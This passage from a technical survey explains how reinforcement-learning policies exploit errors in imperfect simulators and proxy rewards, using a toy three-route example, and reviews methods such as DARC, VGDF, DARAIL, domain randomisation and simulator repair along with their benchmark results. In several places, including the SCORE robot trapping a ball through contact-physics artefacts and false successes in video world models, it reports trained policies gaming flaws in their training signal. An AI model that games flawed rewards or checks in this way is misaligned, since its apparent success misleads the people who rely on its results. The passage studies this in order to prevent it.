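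For the three routes, the gradients differ at every point in the triangle. If a traveller who picks each route a third of the time moves one percentage point from the road to the bridge, J_sim rises from 8.5 to 8.51 and J_dep falls from 5.83 to 5.76. The same shift has the same effect elsewhere in the triangle, so even the smallest patch contains a reversed pair.

### Restrictions that don't help, and one that can

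Reversals can occur even among policies that training might produce. The set of near-optimal policies contains an open subset, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies, which strongly favour one action in each state.

For example, a rule could restrict the agent to policies within 0.1 of the best simulated return. Always taking the bridge returns 9 in the simulator and 1 in deployment. Taking the bridge 80% of the time and the gravel 20% returns 8.9 and 2.5, so the policy with the higher simulated return does worse in deployment. The same happens if the rule restricts the agent to policies that take one route at least 99% of the time. Always taking the road returns 8 in both environments, while replacing 1% of those journeys with bridge crossings returns 8.01 in the simulator and 7.93 in deployment.

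DARC's "no exploit" set usually contains an open subset too. Even with a tiny budget, the traveller may still cross the bridge occasionally. That policy and always taking the road are a reversed pair, although the loss is very small. Eysenbach and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Their bound on the gap between simulated and real returns implies that the real returns of any reversed pair in the set differ by at most 4 R_max √(ε/2).

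A support constraint can work differently, because it fixes the probabilities of some actions at exactly zero. The mixtures of road and gravel form one edge of the triangle. The theorem doesn't apply to this edge because it has no area, and the edge contains no reversals. But the theorem does apply to the smaller task made up of the remaining actions. A support constraint therefore removes every reversal only if, on the policies that remain, the simulator and deployment are equivalent or one of them is trivial. The guarantee for SCORE assumes a correct ranking of this kind.

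All these results concern tasks with finitely many states and actions, where the policy observes the whole state. A robot's joint angles and motor commands vary continuously, so the theorem does not formally cover the robot experiments with DARC and SCORE. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves continuous and partially observed tasks to future work.

### Finite sets of policies

A finite set of policies contains no open subset, because any small enough change to a policy in the set gives a policy outside it. The set can still be large. In a task with finitely many states and actions, for example, it could consist of all the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

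Suppose the traveller must commit to one route, and the simulated bridge holds with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9. The bridge then returns 8 in the simulator, the same as the road, while in deployment it ranks below the road. The gravel ranks first in both. No pair is reversed, even though the dynamics are neither trivial nor equivalent. If the traveller may mix routes, however, a reversal is possible. Taking the bridge 98% of the time and the gravel 2% returns 8.01 in the simulator, just above the road, but only 1.15 in deployment.

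For rewards, Skalse and colleagues prove that a harmless disagreement like this always exists on a finite set of policies. Their proof gradually changes a reward R into another reward that ranks some policies in the opposite order. Two policies must tie before they swap places, so stopping at the first tie gives a reward that ranks the policies differently from R but does not reverse the order of any two.

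*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small error in this theorem, which originally required only that the set contain two policies with different visit counts. If the set has exactly two policies, a second reward can rank them in the same order, in the opposite order or as a tie. The same order makes the rewards equivalent, a tie makes the second reward trivial, and the opposite order is a harmful disagreement, so a harmless disagreement is impossible. The same problem arises with more policies if their visit counts lie on one line, because a reward that ties two policies with different visit counts then ties them all. The corrected theorem excludes this case, which is rare in practice.

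The theorem has no counterpart for dynamics. The proof needs a reward that reverses a ranking, and −R always does so, but transition probabilities have no negative version. In some tasks no change in the dynamics affects the ranking at all. The paper's counterexample has two states and two actions, which we can picture as two rooms with the same two buttons, A and B. Pressing A earns a point in the first room, and pressing B earns a point in the second. An episode starts in either room with equal probability, and the dynamics determine which room comes next. With a discount factor of 0.9, three policies have these returns:

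| Policy | Return, whatever the dynamics |
|---|---|
| Always press the button that earns a point | 10 |
| Always press A | between 0.5 and 9.5 |
| Always press the button that earns nothing | 0 |

The policy of always pressing A earns a point only in the first room. The agent starts there half the time, so the policy's return is at least 0.5. The agent starts in the second room the other half, so the return is at most 9.5 out of a possible 10. The three policies therefore keep the same order under all dynamics.

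Every pair of dynamics is equivalent for these policies, so no pair can disagree harmlessly. The paper's remark that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets" is misleading in this example, since no error in the dynamics could cause a reversal.

The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets allow a harmless disagreement between dynamics, and says a simple condition is unlikely to exist. An answer would have limited practical use, because a designer could know that some inaccurate simulator is harmless without knowing whether a particular one is.

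### Ignoring small reversals

Since reversals are almost unavoidable, the paper also defines a weaker condition that ignores small ones. Two sets of dynamics are ε-exploitable if the set of policies contains π and π′ such that

J_sim(π) − J_sim(π′) > ε and J_dep(π′) − J_dep(π) > ε

Here ε is an amount of return, unlike DARC's budget. The two gaps add up to the amount by which the simulator overrates π plus the amount by which it underrates π′. The simulation lemma bounds each of these errors. If that bound is at most ε, the gaps add up to at most 2ε, so they can't both exceed ε.

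Setting Lobel and Parr's limit equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) gives the safe horizon:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

As in the lemma, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest total variation distance between simulated and real next-state distributions. If the effective horizon is at most H, the dynamics are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01,

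H = [2 + √(0 + 400)] / 2 = 11

which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. The largest possible return at that horizon is 11, so a reversal of 1 point is about 9% of it.

| Tolerated reversal ε | H for δ = 0.1 | H for δ = 0.01 | H for δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 11 | 32.6 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 25.4 | 73.7 |

A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ). By this rule, planning ten times as far with the same tolerance requires a simulator a hundred times as accurate. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 1, the exact formula requires δ to be about 0.0001.

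Any longer horizon can be unsafe. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step on which it is upright, and can take short or long steps. In the simulator, short steps never make it fall, and each long step does so with probability 0.01. In deployment, these probabilities are swapped. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe gait returns 11 and the risky one 10, so the gait that is better in the simulator is better there by exactly 1 point and worse in deployment by exactly 1 point. At a horizon of 100, the safe gait returns 100 and the risky one about 50, so both differences grow to about 50 points.

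Many simulators cause much smaller reversals than this worst case. The paper compares its bound with actual reversals in a three-state task, for policies that use the same action probabilities in every state. In two exploitable examples, where the maximum return was 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bounds were 8.79 and 8.52. Both simulators were very inaccurate, with δ at 0.81 and 0.64.

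The definition of ε-exploitability can miss large losses because it requires a large gap in both environments. The three routes differ by at most 1 point in the simulator, so they are not 1-exploitable, yet the traveller who trains there loses 7.5 points. Skalse and colleagues had suggested a different relaxation for rewards, which counts a reversal if the gap in true return alone exceeds ε. Adapted to dynamics, it would measure the reversal between the bridge and the gravel as 7.5 points, the traveller's actual loss.

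Keeping within the safe horizon does protect against such losses, because every policy's simulated return is then within ε of its real return. A policy that is optimal in the simulator therefore earns at most 2ε less in deployment than the best policy would. Restricting the policies can also lengthen the safe horizon, because δ then has to cover only the states and actions that the allowed policies can reach.

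### From a reversed pair to a bad result

The inevitability theorem guarantees only that the set contains a reversed pair. For example, the set of policies that return at least 8.4 in deployment contains one. Always taking the gravel returns 8.5 in both environments, while taking the bridge 1% of the time and the gravel otherwise returns 8.505 in the simulator and 8.425 in deployment. But a traveller who trains within this set can lose at most 0.1 in deployment compared with always taking the gravel.

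*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on how often reversals do harm. Karwowski and colleagues paired randomly chosen rewards with altered versions in small tasks such as grid worlds, then optimised the altered versions with increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true return first rose and then fell. Most of the pairs must have been hackable, because randomly altered rewards are rarely equivalent to the originals. In the other experiments, the true return may still have ended well below the best possible. The percentage also depends on the choice of tasks, and the experiments varied rewards, not dynamics. The decline was less severe for short-sighted agents, which is consistent with the idea of a safe horizon.

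Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) consider the definition by Skalse and colleagues too restrictive and instead define reward hacking by the policy that training produces. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and call a proxy reward reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy's. They prove that penalising a policy for visiting different states and actions from the base policy can guarantee an improvement in true return, and that a weaker penalty is enough when the correlation is higher.

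If the base policy picks routes at random and returns 5.8, training that ends on the bridge would count as exploitation under a similar definition, but training that ends on the road would not. If the base policy copies the 100 people who took the road or the gravel, it returns 8.05, and even the road would return slightly less than that.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests correlation as a possible basis for a finer measure of exploitation. The correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use would always be 1, however wrong the simulator's dynamics were, because the simulator and deployment share a reward function. A version for dynamics would instead have to compare something that depends on them, such as the expected return after each action.

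## What does the restriction cost?

A rule that keeps the traveller off the bridge may also rule out the gravel, which is the best route in deployment. The loss in deployment performance under a restriction therefore depends on both the good policies it removes and the simulator errors it still lets policies exploit.

Let C be the set of allowed policies, whatever rule defines it. Training finds π_C, the policy in C with the highest J_sim. Let π* be the best of all policies in deployment, and π′ the best one in C. We can call J_dep(π*) − J_dep(π′) the exclusion loss, since it is what the designer gives up by ruling out better policies. Let g(C) be the largest difference between J_sim and J_dep for any policy in C. Then

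J_dep(π′) ≤ J_sim(π′) + g(C)
≤ J_sim(π_C) + g(C)
≤ J_dep(π_C) + 2g(C)

This is the argument behind DARC's guarantee, with π′ in place of π*. Adding the exclusion loss gives a limit on the total loss:

J_dep(π*) − J_dep(π_C) ≤ [J_dep(π*) − J_dep(π′)] + 2g(C)

Removing policies from C can raise the exclusion loss but never lower it, and it can lower g(C) but never raise it. If the traveller may use all three routes, the exclusion loss is zero and g(C) is 8, so the limit is 16 points, while the actual loss is 7.5. If only the road and the gravel are allowed, the limit and the actual loss are both zero. If only the road is allowed, both are 0.5.

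The limit can be much too high. In the example where the simulator omits a 3-point toll on every route, g(C) is at least 3 even though the toll never changes which route is best.

Eysenbach and colleagues' guarantee for DARC covers the special case in which the exclusion loss is zero, because their proof places π* inside the set. Their limit of 4 R_max √(ε/2) is an upper bound on 2g(C).

### How the traveller spends a KL budget

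Suppose D(π) can be at most ε and there is no entropy term. D(π) is 1.76 nats for always taking the bridge and for always taking the gravel, but the bridge's simulated gain over the road is twice the gravel's. The traveller therefore takes the bridge on a fraction ε/1.76 of journeys and the road on the rest. The loss compared with always taking the gravel is 0.5 + 7ε/1.76, or roughly 0.5 + 4ε.

| Budget ε (nats) | Journeys over the bridge | Exclusion loss | g(C) | Limit on the loss | Actual loss |
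|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 0.47 | 0.46 | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.36 | 2.28 | 4.91 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 57% | 0.22 | 4.55 | 9.32 | 4.48 |
| 1.76 or more | 100% | 0 | 8 | 16 | 7.50 |

The exclusion loss falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows policies that take the gravel more often, although training never selects those policies.

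Without the bridge, the budget would go to the gravel, and the loss would fall steadily from 0.5 to zero. The best budget would be at least 1.76 nats, whereas with the bridge it is zero.

An intermediate budget can also be best. Suppose the real gravel slides left with probability 0.6 instead of 0.1, so that always taking it uses only 0.23 nats. The gravel now gives more simulated profit per nat than the bridge. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the traveller takes the gravel 44% of the time and loses 0.28. With 0.23 nats, the traveller always takes the gravel and loses nothing. With 0.5 nats, the traveller sometimes crosses the bridge instead and loses 1.34.

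### Comparing values instead of probabilities

*Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a grid world in which DARC's restriction keeps the agent from reaching its goal. The simulator and deployment have different layouts, so some of the moves the agent needs lead to different next states in each. DARC penalizes those moves heavily, and the agent gets stuck in a room, even though the differing next states are about equally good in deployment, much like the two sides of the gravel.

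Their alternative is to compare what the next states are worth. Let V(s′) be the real expected return of policy π from state s′ onwards. The difference between J_sim(π) and J_dep(π) is at most the sum, over the steps of a simulated episode, of the expected discounted values of

|Σ (p_sim(s′ | s, a) − p_dep(s′ | s, a)) V(s′)|

where the sum inside the bars runs over next states. For the bridge this quantity is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and for the gravel it is zero. A budget for this quantity would never exclude the gravel. With a budget of 0.1, the traveller would cross the bridge on 1.25% of journeys and otherwise take the gravel, losing 0.09.

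The difficulty is that V depends on the real dynamics, which the designer doesn't know. Xu and colleagues estimate it in their method, VGDF, which works in three steps:

1. Train an ensemble of networks on deployment data to predict where an action leads.
2. For each simulated transition, use these networks to predict next states in deployment, and estimate the value of each.
3. Check how well the value of the simulated next state fits the predicted values, and learn from only the best-fitting 25% of each simulated batch.

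VGDF discards suspicious experience instead of penalising it. However, it keeps a fixed quarter of each batch, even if every transition in the batch is misleading.

Xu and colleagues tested VGDF on eight tasks with four simulated robots. For each robot, they restricted some joints in one task and changed the size of some limbs in the other. Each method had a million steps in the simulator and 100,000 in deployment. VGDF matched or beat a policy trained for a million steps in deployment on four of the eight tasks. DARC was competitive in only two of the environments. A policy trained in the simulator and then trained further in deployment beat VGDF on two tasks.

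Discarding data was not always necessary. When Xu and colleagues kept all the simulated transitions, the policy did very well with restricted joints but failed with changed limbs. A further test, using fixed simulator records from six tasks, compared VGDF with H2O, which gives less weight to simulated transitions that are unlikely in deployment according to classifiers. VGDF, with an added imitation term, did better on all three tasks with changed limbs, but H2O did better on two of the three with restricted joints.

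### When the penalty is not enough

A restriction can also fail by leaving too large a gap between a policy's returns in the simulator and in deployment. Guo and colleagues measured both returns for DARC's policies. In one set of tests, a joint was broken in the simulator but worked in deployment. In the other, gravity was 1.5 times as strong in deployment.

| Task | DARC, simulator | DARC, deployment | DARAIL, deployment | Best policy in deployment |
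|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah, broken joint | 6,995 | 4,133 | 7,067 | 8,543 |
| Ant, broken joint | 5,197 | 4,280 | 5,357 | 6,183 |
| Walker, broken joint | 3,896 | 2,669 | 4,366 | 3,899 |
| Half cheetah, gravity | 4,897 | 653 | 4,093 | 6,894 |
| Ant, gravity | 2,170 | 1,587 | 3,472 | 5,320 |
| Walker, gravity | 4,130 | 257 | 4,409 | 4,254 |

The half cheetah and the walker lost most of their return when gravity changed. A robot can't avoid gravity the way it can avoid using one joint. If every policy encounters a similar mismatch, the penalty has little effect on which policy scores highest, as in the archery example.

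Guo and colleagues argue that DARC finds good sequences of states in the simulator, but that the same actions lead to different states in deployment. Their own method, DARAIL, therefore trains a second policy to reproduce those state sequences under the real dynamics, without copying the actions. It still trains mostly in the simulator, weighting transitions by p_dep/p_sim, which the classifiers estimate. In the traveller example, DARAIL would still not take the gravel, because if DARC takes the road, a policy that imitates it does too.

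DARAIL beat DARC in deployment on all six tasks in the table and on two tasks with a robot arm. It uses more deployment data because it runs DARC first, but DARC still did worse when given the same amount.

Importance weighting, a simpler method that uses the estimated ratios to weight the updates of an ordinary learning algorithm, also beat DARC in seven of these eight comparisons. This conflicts with Eysenbach and colleagues' finding that importance weighting performs poorly. The limits on the weights may explain part of the difference. Guo and colleagues clipped the weights to between 0.01 and 100, and found that the method did much worse with other limits.

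### Does any method win on every kind of shift?

Each of these papers chose its own tasks, so their results are hard to compare. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore built a common benchmark, *ODRL*. It varies friction, gravity, joints and limbs for four walking or running robots, the layout of mazes, and the fingers of a robot hand. Their main comparison used 16 locomotion tasks, four mazes and four hand tasks. Each method had a million simulator steps and 100,000 deployment steps, with five random seeds.

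No method did best on every task. PAR, which penalises the reward according to differences between learned representations of the two environments, had the best results on locomotion, and VGDF was about as good. Both did badly with the robot hand, where only DARC and a version of it that uses the classifiers for importance weighting did comparatively well. Several of the researchers had worked on PAR or VGDF, which makes their report of those failures more credible.

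No method achieved a meaningful return in the mazes, which were a harder version of the missing-barrier problem that DARC had solved in a small grid world. The failure may be due more to the difficulty of exploration than to the restrictions, because the robot had to control four legs and received a reward only at the goal.

One baseline trained an ordinary algorithm on transitions from both environments, as if they came from a single one, and did well on many kinds of shift between them.

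The three routes suggest why this can work. If the traveller learns from ten simulated bridge crossings for every real one, the bridge appears to hold about 83% of the time and to be worth about 8.3. The gravel is worth 8.5, so the traveller takes it instead. Unlike the KL penalty, mixing the data does not make a harmless mismatch harmful. But it gives no protection if real crossings are too rare. With 20 simulated crossings for each real one, the bridge appears to be worth about 8.6, and the traveller crosses it.

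Two papers from 2026 report better averages, with exceptions. One of them, *DADiff*, trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, on next states from deployment. The worse the network is at removing noise from a simulated next state, the larger the estimated mismatch between the simulator and deployment. One version subtracts this estimate from the reward, and the other discards the transitions with the largest estimates. The first version improved performance by an average of 8.7% over 16 tasks. On three tasks, including a half cheetah with altered thighs and a one-legged robot with a big head, methods that change the reward did poorly, while discarding data worked about as well as VGDF.

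*DADiff* offers a tentative explanation for two of these tasks. The training data contained more low-reward transitions after filtering than after the penalty, and the policy may have learned from these what to avoid.

In *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Yang and Xu (2026) learn from fixed records of both environments. They argue that a single estimate of the mismatch can be too cautious in some regions and not cautious enough in others. Their method, LoDADA, groups transitions with similar next states and trains a separate classifier for each group. It then keeps more of the simulator's records from groups where the estimated KL divergence is small.

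LoDADA's reported improvements over the strongest earlier methods were 15.5% for changes to gravity and friction, 32.7% for changes to the robot's body and 29.3% for local disturbances. But the gains were uneven. On a half cheetah with five times the usual gravity, LoDADA scored 71.1 and ordinary offline training scored 20.9, on a scale where an expert scores 100. With twice the usual gravity, ordinary training did slightly better, at 31.1 against 28.0. DARA, the offline version of DARC, scored below ordinary training at three of the four gravity levels.

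LoDADA estimates more precisely where the environments differ, but it still measures that difference by KL divergence. If the bridge and the gravel were in separate groups, both groups would have the same true divergence.

The size of the change also predicted difficulty poorly. Lyu and colleagues found that almost all methods did well on a simulated ant with severely restricted ankles. All these comparisons used a second simulator as the deployment environment, usually with only one kind of change. A real robot may differ from its simulator in several ways at once.

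### Paying for deployment data

At 20 decisions a second, 100,000 steps take about 83 minutes, not counting the time to put a fallen robot back on its feet. But taking many steps doesn't ensure that they include the right ones. The robot has to cross the bridge to learn that it is dangerous. Ten real crossings score a total of 75 points less on average than ten trips on the gravel road, and the results may still be misleading. There is a 7% chance that the bridge holds in three or more of the ten crossings. If it does, and the classifiers reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, the estimated penalty is less than 1 point, so the bridge's corrected score is higher than the gravel road's.

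In this example, the traveller would learn more from the real returns, which DARC doesn't use. The bridge would have to hold in at least eight of the ten crossings to match the road's average of 8, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. Classifiers are more useful in long tasks, where a transition can be informative even if the episode's return is not.

The restriction can also require more computation. *DADiff* reports that VGDF took more than three times as long to train as the other methods in its comparison, because VGDF has to learn a model of the deployment dynamics.

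### Choosing a budget without a deployment test

The loss inequality alone can't determine the budget, because both the exclusion loss and g(C) depend on real returns. The simulated score can't determine it either, because a looser budget allows every policy that a tighter one does, so the best simulated return never falls as the budget loosens. For the traveller, it rises from 8 with a budget of zero to 9 with a budget of 1.76 nats, while the real return falls from 8 to 1.

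Comparing methods by their simulated scores can also be misleading. Lyu and colleagues plotted returns in the simulator and in deployment for an ant with reduced friction. VGDF did well in deployment but poorly in the simulator, while DARC learned a fairly good policy for the simulator but typically struggled in deployment.

In practice, researchers choose settings by looking at deployment returns. *DADiff* found that the best penalty weight depended on the task and that a poor choice could hurt performance considerably, although on one task weights of 0.5 and 5 worked equally well. The best share of simulated data to keep also varied. For a version of H2O, Lyu and colleagues set one penalty's weight to 10, a thousand times the value recommended in the original H2O paper, because it worked better. The SCORE experiments also used trials on the real robot to compare a range of imitation penalties.

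A short test in deployment can rule out a very bad budget but may miss a moderately bad one. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the traveller's bridge collapses on about 5% of journeys. Ten test journeys would pass without a collapse 59% of the time, and it would take 57 journeys to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

*Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also points out that with little deployment data, it is hard to know in advance whether a simulator will help. Training with it can even give a worse policy than learning from the deployment data alone. The paper's method combines return estimates from the simulator and the deployment environment, and adjusts their weights automatically during training.

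Chen and colleagues measure how far to trust the simulator's value estimate by checking whether it satisfies the Bellman equation in deployment. The bridge's value is 9 in the simulator but 0.1 × 10 = 1 in deployment, where the bridge holds only 10% of the time, so the error is 8. The error is zero for the road and the gravel. The check therefore distinguishes the two mismatches without a hand-picked budget, but it requires real transitions and rewards. They designed the method mainly for robots whose states and actions differ between the two environments.

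A designer who can't test anything in deployment may still be able to put an upper limit on the exclusion loss. If the road's return of 8 is reliable and no route can return more than 10, allowing only the road loses at most 2 points. This argument works only if the simulator is accurate for at least one good policy, and there may be no such policy when the simulator's gravity is wrong.

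## Can the simulator be changed so that there is less to exploit?

Besides restricting policies, a designer can change the simulator so that the policy that scores highest in it also does well in deployment. This would be easy in the bridge example if the designer knew the real odds. Several methods are meant to do this even when the designer doesn't know in advance where the simulator is wrong.

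### Making artefacts too unreliable to use

The oldest of these methods adds noise. In *Noise and the Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot, the Khepera, to avoid obstacles or drive towards a light. They used simulators with different amounts of random noise. The real robot behaved very much like the simulated one when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. The match was worse with no noise or with twice as much. A controller can come to depend on details that never vary in a simulator without noise, or on the noise itself if there is too much of it.

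*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) argues that a very inaccurate and incomplete simulation can still be useful if the right parts of it are unreliable. The designer chooses a small "base set" of real features that are sufficient for the task, and varies them slightly from trial to trial so that controllers tolerate small errors. The designer varies everything else in the simulation, the "implementation aspects", so much that no controller can consistently score well by relying on them.

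Jakobi called the results minimal simulations and tested two of them. In one, a Khepera robot passed a light in a corridor and then, at a junction, had to turn towards the side the light had been on. In the other, a robot hanging from a gantry had to tell a triangle from a square and move towards the triangle. Controllers that scored reliably in simulation also worked robustly on the real robots.

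In the example of the three routes, a designer who distrusts the simulated bridge could choose a new random probability, between 0 and 1, that it holds on each journey. The bridge would then return 5 on average. The same treatment leaves the gravel's return at 8.5, so the traveller takes the gravel, which DARC and MOPO reject. The higher temperature in Ha and Schmidhuber's world model worked similarly, by making the network's errors harder to rely on.

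However, the designer has to know which parts of the simulator to distrust. Feldt's simulated aircraft brakes relied on a number that overflowed the computer's memory, and few designers would think to vary that.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation applies the same idea to neural networks. Each training episode uses random values for properties of the simulator, such as friction, mass, lighting or delay. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

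Training maximises the average return over the simulators, whereas a robust Markov decision process maximises the worst. A short calculation shows when the average is good enough. Let a policy's gap in one simulator be the best possible return there minus the policy's own return. A gap is never negative, and maximising the average return is the same as minimising the average gap. Suppose a simulator identical to deployment makes up a share w of the draws. Then for the trained policy π_R and any other policy π′,

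w × gap_dep(π_R) ≤ average gap(π_R) ≤ average gap(π′)

The real loss is therefore at most π′'s average gap divided by w. This loss is small if a single policy does well in all the simulators and the realistic one is not too rare.

Including the real dynamics among the simulators does not by itself prevent exploitation. If the bridge holds with probability 0.1 in a tenth of the simulators, as in reality, and 0.95 in the rest, crossing it returns 8.65 on average, so the traveller crosses. The real loss is 7.5. Always taking the gravel has an average gap of 0.9, so with that policy as π′ the bound on the loss is 9.

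*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, under mild conditions, transfer can succeed without any real training data if one of the training simulators matches the real environment. It also stresses the importance of memory, because a policy with memory can use past observations to identify which simulator it is in.

For example, suppose the bridge's chance of holding is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and the traveller makes 1,000 journeys. A traveller who always takes the gravel scores on average 0.25 points less per journey than one who knows the bridge's chance of holding. A traveller who tests the bridge five times, and keeps using it only if it held at least three times, scores about 0.05 points less per journey than the one who knows.

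Randomisation does not help with artefacts outside the randomised properties. SCORE randomised several properties of the objects, but the unconstrained policy still exploited the simulator's contact physics to trap the ball. Every randomised version of the simulator used the same contact calculation, so the trick worked in all of them.

### A game between the simulator and a policy

A designer can instead search for the errors and correct them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* describes this as a game. One player looks for the policy whose simulated and real returns differ most. The other changes the simulator to reduce that difference:

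min over simulators of max over policies of |J_sim(π) − J_dep(π)|

If the largest difference is ε, a policy that is optimal in the simulator loses at most 2ε in deployment. The gravel adds nothing to the objective because the difference there is zero. The 3-point toll that the simulator omits on every route does add to it, although that error is harmless.

This objective matters most when the simulator can't be right about everything. Suppose the real gravel slides left with probability 0.9, and the simulator must use one probability p for both sliding left and the bridge holding. Ordinary fitting to records of 990 gravel journeys and 10 bridge crossings gives p ≈ 0.89. The bridge then appears to return 8.9, so the traveller crosses it. Solving the game would instead give p = 0.1, which is badly wrong about the gravel but gives every route its correct return.

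Searching all policies takes a lot of computation, so the paper replaces the policy player with a critic, a network that gives each transition a score between −1 and 1 and is trained to score real outcomes higher than simulated ones. The simulator learns to produce outcomes that the critic can't distinguish from real ones. For a given state and action, the total variation distance between the real and simulated outcome distributions is half the largest possible difference in average score.

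The critic can find errors only where there are data. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the data with action a in state s, and F(s, a) a policy's discounted visit count in deployment. The coverage constant κ is the smallest number for which F(s, a) ≤ κμ(s, a) for every policy, state and action. With rewards between 0 and R_max,

|J_sim(π) − J_dep(π)| ≤ (γR_max / (1 − γ)) × κ × (average total variation distance on the data)

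For a single decision with returns between 0 and 10, the first factor is 10. In the earlier example with 990 recorded road journeys and 10 bridge crossings, the average distance was 0.008. Always taking the bridge requires κ = 100, so the bound is 10 × 100 × 0.008 = 8, which equals the bridge's actual difference. If nobody had crossed the bridge, κ would be infinite.

The bound is weak for long tasks, even with ideal data. Visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ) and the shares in the data add up to 1, so κ is at least 100 when γ is 0.99. With R_max = 1 and an average distance of 0.01, the bound is at least 99 out of a possible 100.

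The critic also no longer takes the returns into account. It treats the gravel as no better simulated than the bridge, and the paper acknowledges that this simplification removes the "strategic, policy-aware aspect" of the game.

### Looking for errors by reinforcement learning

To improve coverage, someone has to collect data where the simulator is wrong. The paper turns this into another reinforcement learning problem, which it calls the Error-MDP. The states, actions and dynamics are the real ones, but the reward for each step is the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated next states. A policy that maximises this reward seeks out the simulator's errors. If L limits how fast a policy's simulated value changes from one state to another, then

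largest difference in return ≤ γL × highest total error reward

The paper presents this as a duality and concludes that finding the worst policy is equivalent to maximising one-step error, but its proof gives only an upper bound, so the two policies can differ. If the error measure puts the left and right sides of the gravel further apart than a successful crossing and a collapse, the error-seeking policy takes the gravel, where the simulated and real returns match exactly. Maximising error is a reasonable way to search for exploitable mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily find the worst one first.

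The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the data-collecting policy in deployment.
2. Train the critic to separate real transitions from simulated ones.
3. Update the simulator to fool the critic.
4. Update the data-collecting policy to seek transitions with large errors.

In practice the last step also rewards success at the real task, with a weight α, so that a robot doesn't spend its time collecting data on how it moves after a fall. This added reward can leave the error that matters uncorrected. Suppose the simulator is already right about the gravel, so the gravel earns no error reward, while crossing the bridge earns 0.8. The collector's total reward is then 0.8 + α for the bridge and 8.5α for the gravel. If α is above about 0.11, the collector chooses the gravel, and the simulator's mistake about the bridge is not corrected.

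### What the experiments compared

The paper's first large test used five simulated control tasks with 3 to 23 state dimensions. The initial data under-represented situations such as ground contact and joint limits. The new method reduced prediction error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary fitting. On the pendulum task, its average error was higher (0.076 against 0.055), but its error in the difficult region was lower (0.081 against 0.178). The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it kept collecting samples from difficult regions, while the ordinary simulator learned only from the initial data.

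A second test was fairer and more relevant to exploitation. Both methods had a million steps in the deployment environment. The baseline collected data with a policy that pursued the task reward, while the new method used a policy that also sought out the simulator's errors. The researchers then trained a fresh policy entirely inside each finished simulator. The four tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, controlling a pendulum and controlling a two-jointed arm. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible return on all four, while the baseline's policies failed on three.

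Training a fresh policy is a stronger check than testing existing ones, because the new policy can learn to exploit any errors that remain. The improvement probably comes more from the data than from the game's objective. The critic guided data collection, but the researchers fitted the final simulator to that data by ordinary likelihood.

The deployment environment in these tests was itself a physics simulator. At 20 decisions a second, a million steps would take a real robot about 14 hours. Standard algorithms usually learn such small tasks directly in fewer than a million steps, so the tests show that one can repair a simulator but not that doing so saves data.

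### Imagined successes in video models

Work from 2026 on robot arms applies similar repairs to video world models. The policies take camera images and a written instruction. A video network predicts the next images, and a second network classifies them as success or failure. The predicted video may show the gripper lifting an object that the real gripper would have missed. Training then rewards the actions that led to this false success.

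*WoVR* changes the training procedure in two ways to counter this. First, some simulated episodes start from recorded images just before the point where the policy tends to fail, so the video model has less time to accumulate errors before reaching it. Second, the researchers stop partway through training, record the improved policy in deployment and retrain the video model on those recordings as well.

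They tested the method on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks that served as the deployment environment. Starting from a policy that had seen one demonstration per task, *WoVR* raised the average success rate over four groups of tasks from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier video-model method, WMPO, reached 50.9%, and training directly in LIBERO with the same 2,500 episodes per group reached 44.6%. On two of the groups, the researchers also removed the changes one at a time:

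| Recordings used for the video model | Starts near critical moments | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| No training in a video model | – | 50.0% |
| 1,500 of the original policy | Yes | 75.8% |
| 2,500 of the original policy | Yes | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the original policy, 1,000 of the improved one | No | 79.7% |
| 1,500 of the original policy, 1,000 of the improved one | Yes | 82.5% |

Most of the gain came simply from training in the video model. With the amount of data held fixed, using recordings of the improved policy added 5 points, and starting near critical moments added about 3. Before retraining, success in the video model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind, but the gap was smaller afterwards.

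The gains carried over to real robots. On three tasks with a Franka arm, average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On a less precise arm, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%. Each method was tested 30 times on each task.

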